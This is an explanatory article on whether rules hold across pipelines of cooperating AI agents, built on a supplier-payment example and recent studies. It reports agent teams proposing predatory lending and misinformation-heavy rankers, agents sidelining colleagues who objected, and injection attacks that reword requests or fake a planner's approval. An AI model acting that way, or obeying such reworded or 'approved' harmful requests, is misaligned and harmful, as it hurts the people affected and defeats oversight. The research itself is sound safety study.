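# Whether ethical constraints hold at the system level in pipelines of cooperating AI agents

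## Agent pipelines and the constraints placed on them

An agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another until they finish it. Companies use pipelines to write software, do research, analyse data and answer customers. The constraints on the agents come from the law, company policy, the wishes of whoever set the task, and the standards that a developer trains into the underlying model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety research considers only how individual models behave. Such research leaves open whether a group of agents will follow a rule that each agent would follow alone.

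### Agents, tool calls and traces

Shen and colleagues use "agent" for a single language model whose role comes from a prompt. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Under the two definitions combined, an agent has a role, instructions and tools, and chooses its own next steps.

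An ordinary program called the harness runs the model in a loop. At each step, it gives the model a context made up of its instructions, the task and the results of its earlier steps. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request to run some piece of software with particular arguments. A tool call might query a database, send an email or transfer money. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model only writes text, so a rule about what an agent may do is mostly a rule about which tool calls may run.

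A trace is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result in order. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call it the execution path and sort its steps by what can go wrong. A call to a language model can give a different output each time. A call to a tool follows a fixed format, and the concern is which data it reads, changes or sends. Delegating to another agent starts a new path within the first. The same agent may take a different path each time it runs the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

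### Who can pass work to whom

The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can pass work or messages to which others. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, finds three common topologies. In a chain, work moves through a fixed sequence of agents. MetaGPT, a framework for software projects, uses a chain in which standard documents pass from role to role. In a star, one controller gives tasks to specialised workers, as in many systems built with the AutoGen framework. In a mesh, agents interact directly without a central controller, as in social simulations.

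In a star, the controller is called the orchestrator. It splits the task, assigns the parts to subagents and collects the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. Peer networks vary more. Members of a Claude agent team can message each other directly and share a task list, while agents in other systems read from and write to a common store. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) traces direct messages, a mediator and a shared "blackboard" to classic work on distributed problem solving, which predates language models.

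A handoff is the message or document through which one agent passes work to the next. Some developers use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff moves control of the conversation to a specialist, while a manager that calls specialists "as tools" keeps ownership of the reply. Both arrangements count as handoffs in the wider sense because one agent depends on what another chose to write down.

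*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines topology as a directed graph whose nodes are agents, where an edge from *u* to *v* permits *u* to send messages to *v*. It specifies decision authority separately, since two systems with identical graphs can differ in which agent accepts an intermediate result or commits to the final one. This distinction matters for constraints because an agent that can only warn the agent making a payment is much less able to enforce them than one that can stop the payment.

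### Why people split tasks, and what each agent can see

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three reasons to split a task among agents. The first is to keep each model's context small, because a model's answers can get worse as its context fills with material that the current step does not need. A subagent might read thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) of a customer's order history and return only the fifty or hundred that matter. The second is to work in parallel. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent with several subagents found them, but a single agent searching step by step did not. The third is to let agents specialise. An agent with more than about twenty tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some roles need conflicting instructions, since an agent should follow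 rules rigidly when checking compliance but not when brainstorming.

According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The benefit of splitting work among agents depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 configurations of models, tasks and topologies. Multi-agent performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on the last. They describe a "coordination tax" that arises because a team has to compress what it has learned into messages, which loses information, while a single agent keeps everything in one running memory.

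How much gets lost depends partly on defaults that a user never sees. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building Claude agents, lists what an ordinary subagent starts with: its own instructions, the prompt that the parent agent wrote for it, its tool definitions and, unless the developer leaves it out, a file of standing project instructions. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or instructions. Only its final message travels back, and the parent may summarise that again before anyone reads it. A rule that the user typed into the conversation therefore reaches a subagent only if the orchestrator repeats it, although a rule in the project file normally arrives by itself. (A "fork", a special kind of subagent, copies the whole conversation.)

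OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the documentation of a rival toolkit, describes the opposite default, in which the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter. The toolkit includes a filter that removes tool calls. Neither default is safe for every rule.

### The supplier-payment example

A company might ask its agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare the batch, subject to four rules. The agents may not pay anything until a manager approves. Bank details must stay within the finance team. Someone must screen every supplier against sanctions lists, the official lists of people and firms with whom business is forbidden. If payments to one supplier exceed 50,000 dollars in a month, a second person must sign.

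Four agents share the job:

- The orchestrator receives the request and the rules, assigns the parts and reports to the manager.
- The records agent reads invoices, the supplier register and the ledger of past payments.
- The screening agent, which works for the compliance department, searches the sanctions lists.
- The payments agent builds the batch in the bank's system and holds the tool that releases money.

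In an ordinary run, the orchestrator requests the open invoices from the records agent, which reads several dozen documents and returns a one-page list of names, amounts and account numbers. The orchestrator sends the names to the screening agent, which reports any matches. The orchestrator then writes instructions for the payments agent, waits for the manager's approval and tells the payments agent to release the batch.

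Under the Claude default, the payments agent receives only the prompt the orchestrator writes, not the user's request, the invoices or the screening results. If the orchestrator leaves out the approval rule, the payments agent doesn't receive it. With full histories, as in the OpenAI default, the payments agent would receive the rule. But the screening agent would also receive the suppliers' account numbers, which conflicts with the rule on bank details because that agent is outside the finance team.

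### Kinds of constraint

The approval rule requires a person either to take an action or to agree to it before an agent does. Checking compliance requires a record of what has already happened in the run, as well as the proposed action. Plain access control, which either allows or forbids an agent's use of a tool, cannot express this rule, because whether a payment is allowed depends on whether the manager has already approved it.

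The rule on bank details restricts the flow of information. It covers messages between agents as well as emails to outsiders, and whether it has been broken may depend on what several agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers apart from its traders. Checking that barrier requires a shared record of which agent has accessed which data, because one agent's history does not show what the others have accessed.

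A routine payment to a supplier may become unlawful once somebody learns that the supplier is on a sanctions list. The screening agent learns this fact, but the legal duty it triggers must be carried out by the payments agent.

The 50,000-dollar rule caps the month's total payments. Payments can exceed the cap even if every invoice is far below it, and they may be spread over several runs of the pipeline, so even a complete trace of today's run is not enough to check compliance without the ledger. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example, in which a purchasing agent has a limit of 100 dollars per item and 250 dollars per day. They observe that organisations' rules, such as referral thresholds, authority limits and review requirements, mostly apply to the whole run rather than to a single step.

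Other constraints are general norms that a developer trains into a model and that no one at the company wrote down, such as being honest, not helping with serious harm and not discriminating. Anthropic publishes the constitution it trains Claude to follow, and Shen and colleagues use it as their minimum standard of conduct, but they leave open what ethical behaviour in a team of agents should ultimately be. In the payments case, the honesty norm would forbid the orchestrator from telling the manager that everything is in order when two invoices look like duplicates.

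Ordinary code can check some of this. It gives the same verdict on the same input, which a model does not reliably do. Each kind of rule nonetheless leaves something over for judgement:

| Kind of constraint | What code can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved action (manager's approval) | Whether the record holds an approval of this batch before the payment | Whether "looks fine to me" in an email is an approval |
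| Limit on information (bank details) | Whether the recipient is in finance; whether the message contains an account number | Whether a paraphrase gives the details away |
| Legal duty that a fact triggers (sanctions) | Whether a search ran for every supplier and found an exact match | Whether a near match is the same firm |
| Limit on a total (50,000 dollars) | The sum for the month and the number of signatures | Whether two entries in the register are one supplier |
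| General norms (honesty, avoiding harm) | Very little | Almost everything |

Better programming will not eliminate the cases in the right-hand column. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, hands such cases to a second model with a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules, also has code check some rules and a model check others. If it can't find a reliable check for a rule, it keeps the rule as unchecked guidance, and it shelves any rule whose meaning stays unclear.

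Writing a rule into a prompt is weaker than either sort of check. The model samples each decision, so it obeys the rule only with some probability, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) stresses. Past a certain point, each added rule also competes with the others for the model's attention.

### The question

An agent is locally compliant if, judged on its own inputs and actions, it breaks no rule. A system-level constraint is a rule about the whole trace or its outcome, whichever agent acts. Write τ for a trace and τᵢ for agent *i*'s share of it, meaning the inputs that reached the agent and the actions it took. Let Lᵢ be the rules for that agent and C the system-level constraint. The question is then whether, for every trace τ that the pipeline can produce,

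L₁(τ₁) and L₂(τ₂) and … and Lₙ(τₙ) together imply C(τ).

The way agents work does not guarantee that a pipeline will satisfy an ethical constraint whenever each of its steps does. In the formal model of Kim and colleagues, each agent picks its next action from its own history of actions and observations, without access to the full trajectory τ. Kurady and colleagues argue that a pipeline can violate a constraint even when every step passes its own check, and Shen and colleagues report that agents with narrow roles drop constraints that apply to the whole task.

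Whether local compliance is enough to satisfy a system-level constraint depends largely on what Lᵢ contains. Suppose the payments agent's instructions don't mention approval, and it pays as soon as the orchestrator tells it to. The agent has complied locally, but the pipeline has broken the company's rule. Local compliance would have been enough for this constraint if the agent's rules had included "release nothing unless you can find the manager's approval in the record" and the agent had been able to read that record. Part of designing a pipeline is finding local rules strong enough to ensure that the system-level constraint holds, but for some constraints no agent has the inputs that such a rule would need.

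The words "every trace" also matter, because one clean run is evidence about only one path among many. The final output is a poor guide even to that path. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system whose finished patch works and whose closing message looks compliant, although an access token leaked in an internal message along the way. A pipeline that pays nobody breaks none of the four payment rules, so asking whether the rules hold is useful only for pipelines that still get the suppliers paid.

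All of this can go wrong without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues distinguish unwanted actions that somebody provokes, usually by planting instructions in a web page, email or calendar invitation, from those that arise in ordinary work. In their example of the second kind, a web-browsing agent met a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In the payments case, an invoice with hidden text that tells the records agent to change an account number is an attack. If the records agent shortens its list and leaves out the note "new owner since March, please re-screen", the omission arises in ordinary work, and a security team would find no intruder.

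## Why agents that each follow the rules can break them together

The case for checking agents one at a time rests on a short argument:

1. Each agent breaks no rule, judged on its own inputs and actions.
2. Every action in the run is some agent's action.
3. If a run breaks a system-level constraint, at least one action in it breaks a rule for the agent that took it.
4. Therefore the run breaks no system-level constraint.

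The argument is valid. Premise 1 defines local compliance, and premise 2 holds in any pipeline whose harness runs only the tool calls that agents request. Premise 3 holds only for some constraints. It holds for "never pay an account that is not in the supplier register", because a run can break this rule only through a particular payment, and some agent made that payment. It fails for limits on totals, bans on combinations and some decisions made by group vote.

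### Totals

Suppose the company now runs two payments agents, one for each of its offices, and both have invoices from the same supplier. Each agent reads the ledger, finds no payments to the supplier this month and prepares a payment of 30,000 dollars. Company rules require a second signature when payments to a supplier total more than 50,000 dollars in a month, so neither agent requests one. The bank then pays the supplier 60,000 dollars without the second signature. The ledger was correct when each agent read it, but it did not yet include the other agent's payment.

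*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that when several agents share a budget and each checks only its own spending, two payments can each pass their check but together exceed the budget. For example, two agents that share a budget of 10 could each spend 6, for a total of 12.

Database researchers had already worked out the underlying condition. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) show that operations can run at the same time, without communicating, and still preserve a rule about the data if they have a property called invariant confluence. Operations have this property if, whenever two of them start from the same valid state and independently produce valid states, merging the results also produces a valid state. Operations that lack it need coordination. Withdrawals from a bank account lack it, since two withdrawals that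 each leave money in the account can together overdraw it.

One fix is to run the operations one at a time. If each payment follows the rule whatever payments came before it, any number of payments made in sequence will follow it too. The second payments agent would see the first 30,000 dollars in the ledger and ask for another signature. But the check has to happen at the moment of payment, because a language model may work through several steps between reading the ledger and paying, and the ledger can change in the meantime.

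Another solution is to divide the total in advance. A theorem in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives the condition for this to work when agents delegate to subagents. If every agent's budget covers its own spending plus all the budgets it hands out, spending across the whole tree cannot exceed the budget at the top. If each payments agent needs a second signature above 25,000 dollars, agents that follow their own limits will also keep to the company's. But an agent cannot use what another leaves over, so payments of 30,000 and 5,000 dollars would now need a signature that the company's own rule does not require.

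Fixed shares work less well when nobody knows the costs beforehand. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) joined an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system, each of which keeps its own constraints. The two planners spend from the same budget. A plan counts as over budget if it has more than a 10% chance of costing too much. When a workable plan existed, running the three programs in sequence produced an over-budget plan 20.7% of the time. Language models directing the same programs went over budget in 15 to 30% of cases, even with a tool that rechecked their plans.

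Reserving a fixed share of the money for attractions helped only when the share suited the trip. On tight budgets, a 5% reserve led to overruns in 1% of requests and a 30% reserve in 43%. Giving each cost its own safety margin prevented overruns but produced plans for only half as many requests as a single margin on the total. These rates come from a test in which most budgets were close to the trip's minimum cost. When Dev and colleagues weighted the requests by budgets that real users had chosen, the failure rate of the plain sequence fell to 5.2%.

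Heng tested whether showing every agent the running total would keep a team within a shared limit. The task came from TeamBench, a set of tests for agent teams, and allowed a planner, an executor and a verifier 20 commands between them. Ordinary teams went over the limit in all five runs, with a median of 70 commands. Teams that could see the live count still went over in four runs out of five, with a median of 29. No team went over when the harness refused the 21st command, or when the executor had a quota of 14 commands and the verifier a quota of 6. Five runs of one model on one task are weak evidence. The runs with a visible count also test whether agents obey a limit more than whether agents that each follow the rules can break them together, since an agent that knows the limit and sees the team's total has all the information it needs to comply. These runs do suggest that giving agents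 that information is not always enough.

### The information barrier

A ban on a combination can't be divided among agents the way a limit on a total can. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank's information barrier, with an advisory agent on one side and a trading agent on the other. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, both of which its role permits. If the trading agent's reply contains information relevant to the deal, the advisory agent now holds that information together with the restricted data. The two agents have then crossed the barrier, even though neither broke its own rules.

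Access control does not catch this, or a breach of the approval rule, because it does not account for what has already happened in the run. It treats a routine email the same as one an agent sends just after reading confidential data.

Stricter local rules would help somewhat. The bank could forbid advisory agents from contacting the trading side once they have read deal data, and each agent could check that rule against its own history. But the ban would also stop harmless requests, because an advisory agent cannot predict what information the reply will draw on. It would also fail if an orchestrator passed information between the two agents, since they would not be in direct contact. A check that stops only harmful exchanges needs the shared record of what each agent has read, so Kaptein and colleagues define their policies over both that record and the path of a run. Their paper is conceptual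 and does not measure how often agents cross such barriers.

### A theorem about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general proof that safe parts can form dangerous combinations. It models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule S → T makes every capability in the set T available, but only when every capability in the set S is present. The capabilities and rules form a directed hypergraph, which is a graph whose arrows can start from several nodes at once instead of only one.

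The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything that A leads to. To compute it, start with A, fire every rule whose preconditions are all present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T for which there is a rule S → T with S ⊆ Cᵢ

The process stops after at most as many rounds as there are capabilities. Let F be a set of forbidden results. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing from F. Spera proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

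The smallest counterexample has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden result, f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The closures are:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the pair can reach f. In the payments pipeline, u₁ might be the ability to change a supplier's bank details, u₂ the ability to release money, and f a payment to an account that nobody else has checked. Accountants guard against this with separation of duties, a rule that no one person may carry out both steps. Giving the two abilities to different agents doesn't provide the same protection if both follow an orchestrator's instructions, because the orchestrator can have the details changed and then have the money sent.

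The failure can happen only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had just one, two sets together could reach only what one of them could already reach alone, so combining two safe sets would always be safe. Rules with several preconditions seem common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that use several tools. Many of these cases were identified automatically, and the figure measures how tasks depend on their parts, not how often anything went wrong. Most such combinations are harmless, and they are the reason for building pipelines. In Spera's example of booking a trip, the system can find the best price only once it has the customer's profile, the flights and the hotels.

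Spera says the failure "is not a new mathematical observation". The rules are Horn clauses, statements of the form "if a and b, then c", whose logic van Emden and Kowalski worked out in 1976. Petri nets, which model processes as tokens moving between places, show the same behaviour when the tokens persist. Security researchers have studied for decades how people gain forbidden powers by combining permitted ones. Spera claims to contribute an exact statement of the problem for systems of AI agents and methods for checking those systems.

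The theorem concerns what agents can reach, regardless of what they choose to do. An agent that could help pay an unchecked account may decline, but training it to decline does not change the closure. The formal model cannot represent a veto. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so in the model a new reviewer never makes the team safer, although in practice one with the power to block payments obviously could. The model also cannot represent limits on totals, such as a budget, because a capability stays available however often an agent uses it. An unsafe closure is therefore a reason to look for a safeguard, but it does not mean the agents will do harm.

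### Votes among reviewing agents

Pipelines often use several agents to review the same case, in the hope that a majority will correct individual mistakes. Even when every reviewer is consistent, the majority may not be. Suppose that the company will pay an invoice only if the supplier is cleared and the invoice is genuine, and that three agents review both questions:

| | Is the supplier cleared? | Is the invoice genuine? | Should the company pay? |
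|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly. Yet a majority accepts that the supplier is cleared, a majority accepts that the invoice is genuine, and a majority rejects the payment that follows from those two answers. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They adapt it from Kornhauser and Sager, who described the same pattern in a three-judge court deciding whether a contract existed and whether the defendant had breached it.

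The outcome depends on which votes the software counts. If it counts the votes on each of the two questions and derives the decision from the results, it pays an invoice that two of the three reviewers would have refused. If it counts the votes on the payment itself, it refuses an invoice whose file records that both conditions hold. An auditor could object to either outcome without finding a mistake by any one reviewer.

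A more sophisticated counting method does not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider procedures that meet three conditions: they accept any combination of rational individual judgments (universal domain), treat all members alike (anonymity), and treat all questions alike (systematicity). They prove that no such procedure can always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them. Majority voting meets all three conditions, as do requirements for a two-thirds majority or for unanimity.

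A group can avoid this problem in several ways, each with a drawback. It can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, but then it no longer treats all questions equally. It can let one member decide, which means treating members unequally. It can discuss the case until its members' views are similar enough for majority voting to be safe. Agents built on the same model may agree easily, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share the same blind spots. Or the group can accept that it will sometimes reach no verdict. If the company pays only when all three reviewers say yes to both questions, it will delay some good invoices but never pay one over a reviewer's objection, and a delayed payment is usually the less serious mistake.

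The problem also affects numerical estimates. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Averages fail in the same way. Dietrich and List note that such problems also arise when someone combines the inputs of several AI agents. A pipeline that takes the median of its agents' estimates for each line of a forecast can produce an inconsistent forecast.

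### Which constraints compose

Spera's theorem shows that some safe sets have unsafe unions. It does not show that every constraint fails in this way, and in Spera's model none does when each rule has only one precondition. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that safety never composes, though Spera comes close to saying so in writing that an architecture that validates components individually has no formal guarantee of safety for the whole, however careful the design.

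A ban on a type of action holds for the whole pipeline if anyone can tell from a single step whether it breaks the ban, and something enforces the ban at every step. If every step belongs to some agent, and every agent's rules forbid that type of action, then it never occurs in the run. Adding more agents doesn't change this as long as the same rule covers them, including any subagents that start partway through the run.

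Checking each step separately works when the step alone shows whether a rule was broken. For example, code can compare the account number on each payment with the supplier register. But money laundering consists largely of transfers that look ordinary individually, so "never launder money" is a rule about a pattern, even though it sounds like a ban on a single action. More generally, agents may each accept part of a task that any of them would refuse as a whole.

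Many rules about data also compose. Bailis and colleagues examined the twelve consistency rules of TPC-C, a standard database test, and found that ten hold without coordination between the test's operations. Whether a rule composes depends on the operations as well as the rule. For example, a rule against overdrawing an account composes for deposits but not for withdrawals, because two withdrawals that are each within the balance can together exceed it.

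Checking agents in pairs is sometimes, but not always, enough to show that they all agree. Suppose the records agent and the screening agent agree that suppliers A and B are the same firm, the screening agent and the payments agent agree that B and C are the same firm, and the payments agent and the records agent agree that A and C are different firms. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. The contradiction matters for the 50,000-dollar limit because the total depends on which entries belong to one supplier. Heng applies a result from database theory to such cases. Pairwise checks are enough when the pattern of who shares information with whom forms a tree, as in a chain or in a star whose orchestrator holds all the shared facts. When the pattern contains a loop, every pair can pass its check even if the full set of statements is contradictory.

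Heng also tested this with agents that matched terms between several vocabularies. When each agent saw only one pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in 9 of 40 tasks. Checking each pair separately found none of them, while checking the whole network found all nine. The repairs were clumsy, removing 47 matches to resolve the nine contradictions and slightly lowering the accuracy of the result.

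The payment rules and the examples above divide as follows:

| Constraint | Do local rules guarantee it? | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a single action (no payment outside the register) | Yes | A check at every action of every agent |
| Reserved action (no payment before approval) | Yes, if the paying agent can see the approval | A record of approvals that the agent can read |
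| Limit on a total (50,000 dollars a month) | No, unless someone divides the total | Fixed shares, or a check on the joint total when money moves |
| Ban on a combination (information barrier) | Only if the rules also forbid harmless exchanges | A record of what all the agents have read |
| Separation of duties (changing bank details and paying) | No, if one agent can direct both steps | Independent control of the two steps |
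| Decision by vote (cleared, genuine, pay) | No | A decision about which votes take priority |

A "no" in the table means the agents' existing rules are too weak to guarantee the constraint. A designer can often strengthen them, for example by writing contracts that state what each agent may assume about the others.

A single agent that did the whole job in one run would avoid part of the problem, because its own inputs and actions would make up the entire trace. It could add the two 30,000-dollar payments and see that the total exceeds the limit, though it might still break the rule.

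## How teams compare with a single agent on the same task

Researchers can test whether teams do worse than single agents by giving the same task to one agent and to a team running the same model. Shen and colleagues did this in a study they published in April 2026 and later revised. An earlier title stated that AI organizations "are" more effective but less aligned than individual agents. The current title uses "can be", which fits the results better because the difference is large for some models and hard to find in others.

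### A consultancy and a software team

Shen and colleagues built two kinds of team. In one, a consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns email the agents on their contact lists in each round, and a communications director turns their contributions into a proposal for a client. The ten scenarios come from enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each one tempts the agents towards conduct that a regulator has alleged to be unlawful. In one scenario, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans within 18 months, and its data show that it earns most from lower-income and minority customers who refinance or pay late. This scenario is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

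In the software team, a project manager splits the job among coding agents, which approve one another's work. One task is to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. Some articles are misinformation, and Shen and colleagues gave those more views on average, so a program that favors articles with more views will tend to recommend misinformation. The other task is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

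The single agent received the same tasks as the team. In the consultancy, its prompt listed the team's roles and included an instruction to simulate their discussion, so that role-play alone would not explain a difference between the agent and the team. In the software tasks, it could use more iterations than each team member.

Seven AI models from different developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues averaged their scores to limit any one grader's bias. The business rubric came from consulting competitions, and the ethics rubric from Claude's constitution. The researchers scored the software without AI graders, by running each program on new data and measuring either total views and the share of misinformation, or the cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. They then put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

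### Results for Claude Opus 4.1

With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in both settings. One of the widest gaps was in the bank scenario, where the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to Shen and colleagues. In a typical single-agent run, the agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and loans with clear terms. A team proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas, steering them into 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators.

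Refusals account for only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal scores close to the maximum on ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the single agents' lead fell from 2.92 points to 2.27. Removing refusals could bias the comparison if single agents had refused the worst requests, but large gaps also appear within scenarios. In the scenario about growing a social media company, for example, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53 and teams averaged 3.41.

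The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious language. To check, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them. The raters had to judge what each proposal would do if the client carried it out and give no credit for hedging. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people saw a somewhat smaller gap in the same direction. The raters were members of the public rather than ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so Shen and colleagues could not measure how closely raters agreed.

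### What the transcripts show

In the consultancy transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as web search or financial projections, did their tasks without considering ethics. Some agents ignored emails that raised objections and then left the objectors out of later messages. Others accepted a harmful idea and added a caveat, where a single agent would have changed the plan. None of the objectors had the power to stop the proposal.

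In one software run, an agent wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal, while another wrote ranking code that moved an article up the list the more it looked like misinformation. The resulting list was 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The contradiction looks more like a mix-up than an ethical choice. In another run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, without pointing out the conflict.

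These transcripts suggest causes but don't prove them, because Shen and colleagues did not vary how narrow a role was or whether objectors stayed on the email list. They did vary the structure of the consultancy, sampling 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies, mixes of roles and patterns of contact. Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and stars scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. Instructions mattered more, with ethics scores falling as the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics rose.

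Structure can matter more when the agents serve different people. In *Worse Together* (2026), teams of peers running Claude Opus 5 kept to what a user had asked for in 44% of cases, compared with 88% for a coordinator. Putting the house rules in every agent's prompt raised the peers' rate only to 58%.

### Does a better-trained model close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. A smaller gap on the newer model could arise in two ways. The model might be more cautious everywhere, or it might behave better specifically in teams. They fitted a regression to tell these apart:

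score = β₁ · team + β₂ · newer + β₃ · (team × newer) + a constant

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. (In the consultancy, each scenario has its own constant.) The coefficient β₁ is then the gap between team and single agent on Opus 4.1, β₂ is how much the single agent's score changes with the newer model, and β₃ is how much more the team's score changes than the single agent's. The gap on Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. It disappears if β₃ cancels β₁ and stays the same if β₃ is zero. The ethics scores gave these values:

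| Setting | Gap on Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change for single agent (β₂) | Extra change for team (β₃) | Gap on Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

The gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. The teams' business advantage nearly disappeared there too, falling from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

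The consultancy result is less clear than the regression makes it look. Single agents running Opus 4.1 already averaged 0.85 on the 74 proposals that people rated, which is near the top of the ethics scale, so their scores could not rise by 0.4 as the teams' scores did. A model that was more cautious everywhere could therefore also produce a large β₃. The averages also hide some bad runs. Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the car plant and election scenarios.

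Shen and colleagues found no comparable general gap outside the Claude family. GPT-4.1 teams scored about as low on ethics as a single GPT-4.1 agent, which already gave unethical advice, so the lack of a gap does not necessarily mean that teams behave well. GPT-5-mini teams did worse at business than single agents because the model often failed to send emails in the right format. Since OpenAI did not train these models to follow Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded them against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Differences between single agents and teams again appeared in only some scenarios, including the bank's.

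### Separating the parts of a pipeline effect

Moving a task from one agent to a team changes several things at once, including the wording each model reads, the number of chances to refuse, and what each agent believes others have already checked. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three of these changes. In its pipeline, a planner turns a harmful request into steps and an executor responds to them. An attacker has reworded some of the requests to sound like routine work. The study is about misuse, but the same design could measure how ordinary teams treat a rule.

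The study has five conditions:

1. The executor receives the plain request.
2. The executor receives the reworded request.
3. The planner turns the reworded request into steps, which the executor receives as an ordinary message from a user.
4. The planner receives the plain request, and the executor's prompt states that the planner has "validated and approved" the task.
5. The planner receives the reworded request, and the executor's prompt contains the same statement of approval.

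Let C₁ to C₅ be the shares of requests that the executor complies with in each condition. The effect of rewording is C₂ − C₁, the planner's effect is C₃ − C₂, and the effect of apparent approval is C₅ − C₃. Added together, they give C₅ − C₁, the single number that most comparisons report. The main experiment used 30 scenarios, with three runs of each:

| Executor | Plain request alone | Rewording | Planner | Apparent approval | Reworded request in pipeline |
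|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | +21 | −23 | +2 | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | +8 | 0 | −17 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | +14 | +4 | +11 | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6% | +14 | −9 | +16 | 56.7% |

The middle columns are in percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini, two large effects cancel, so the pipeline seems to have no effect. Gemini complied least with plain requests, and its compliance increased the most in the pipeline. Claude was safer in the pipeline, where it complied half as often as it did alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that the architecture has no single, stable "pipeline effect".

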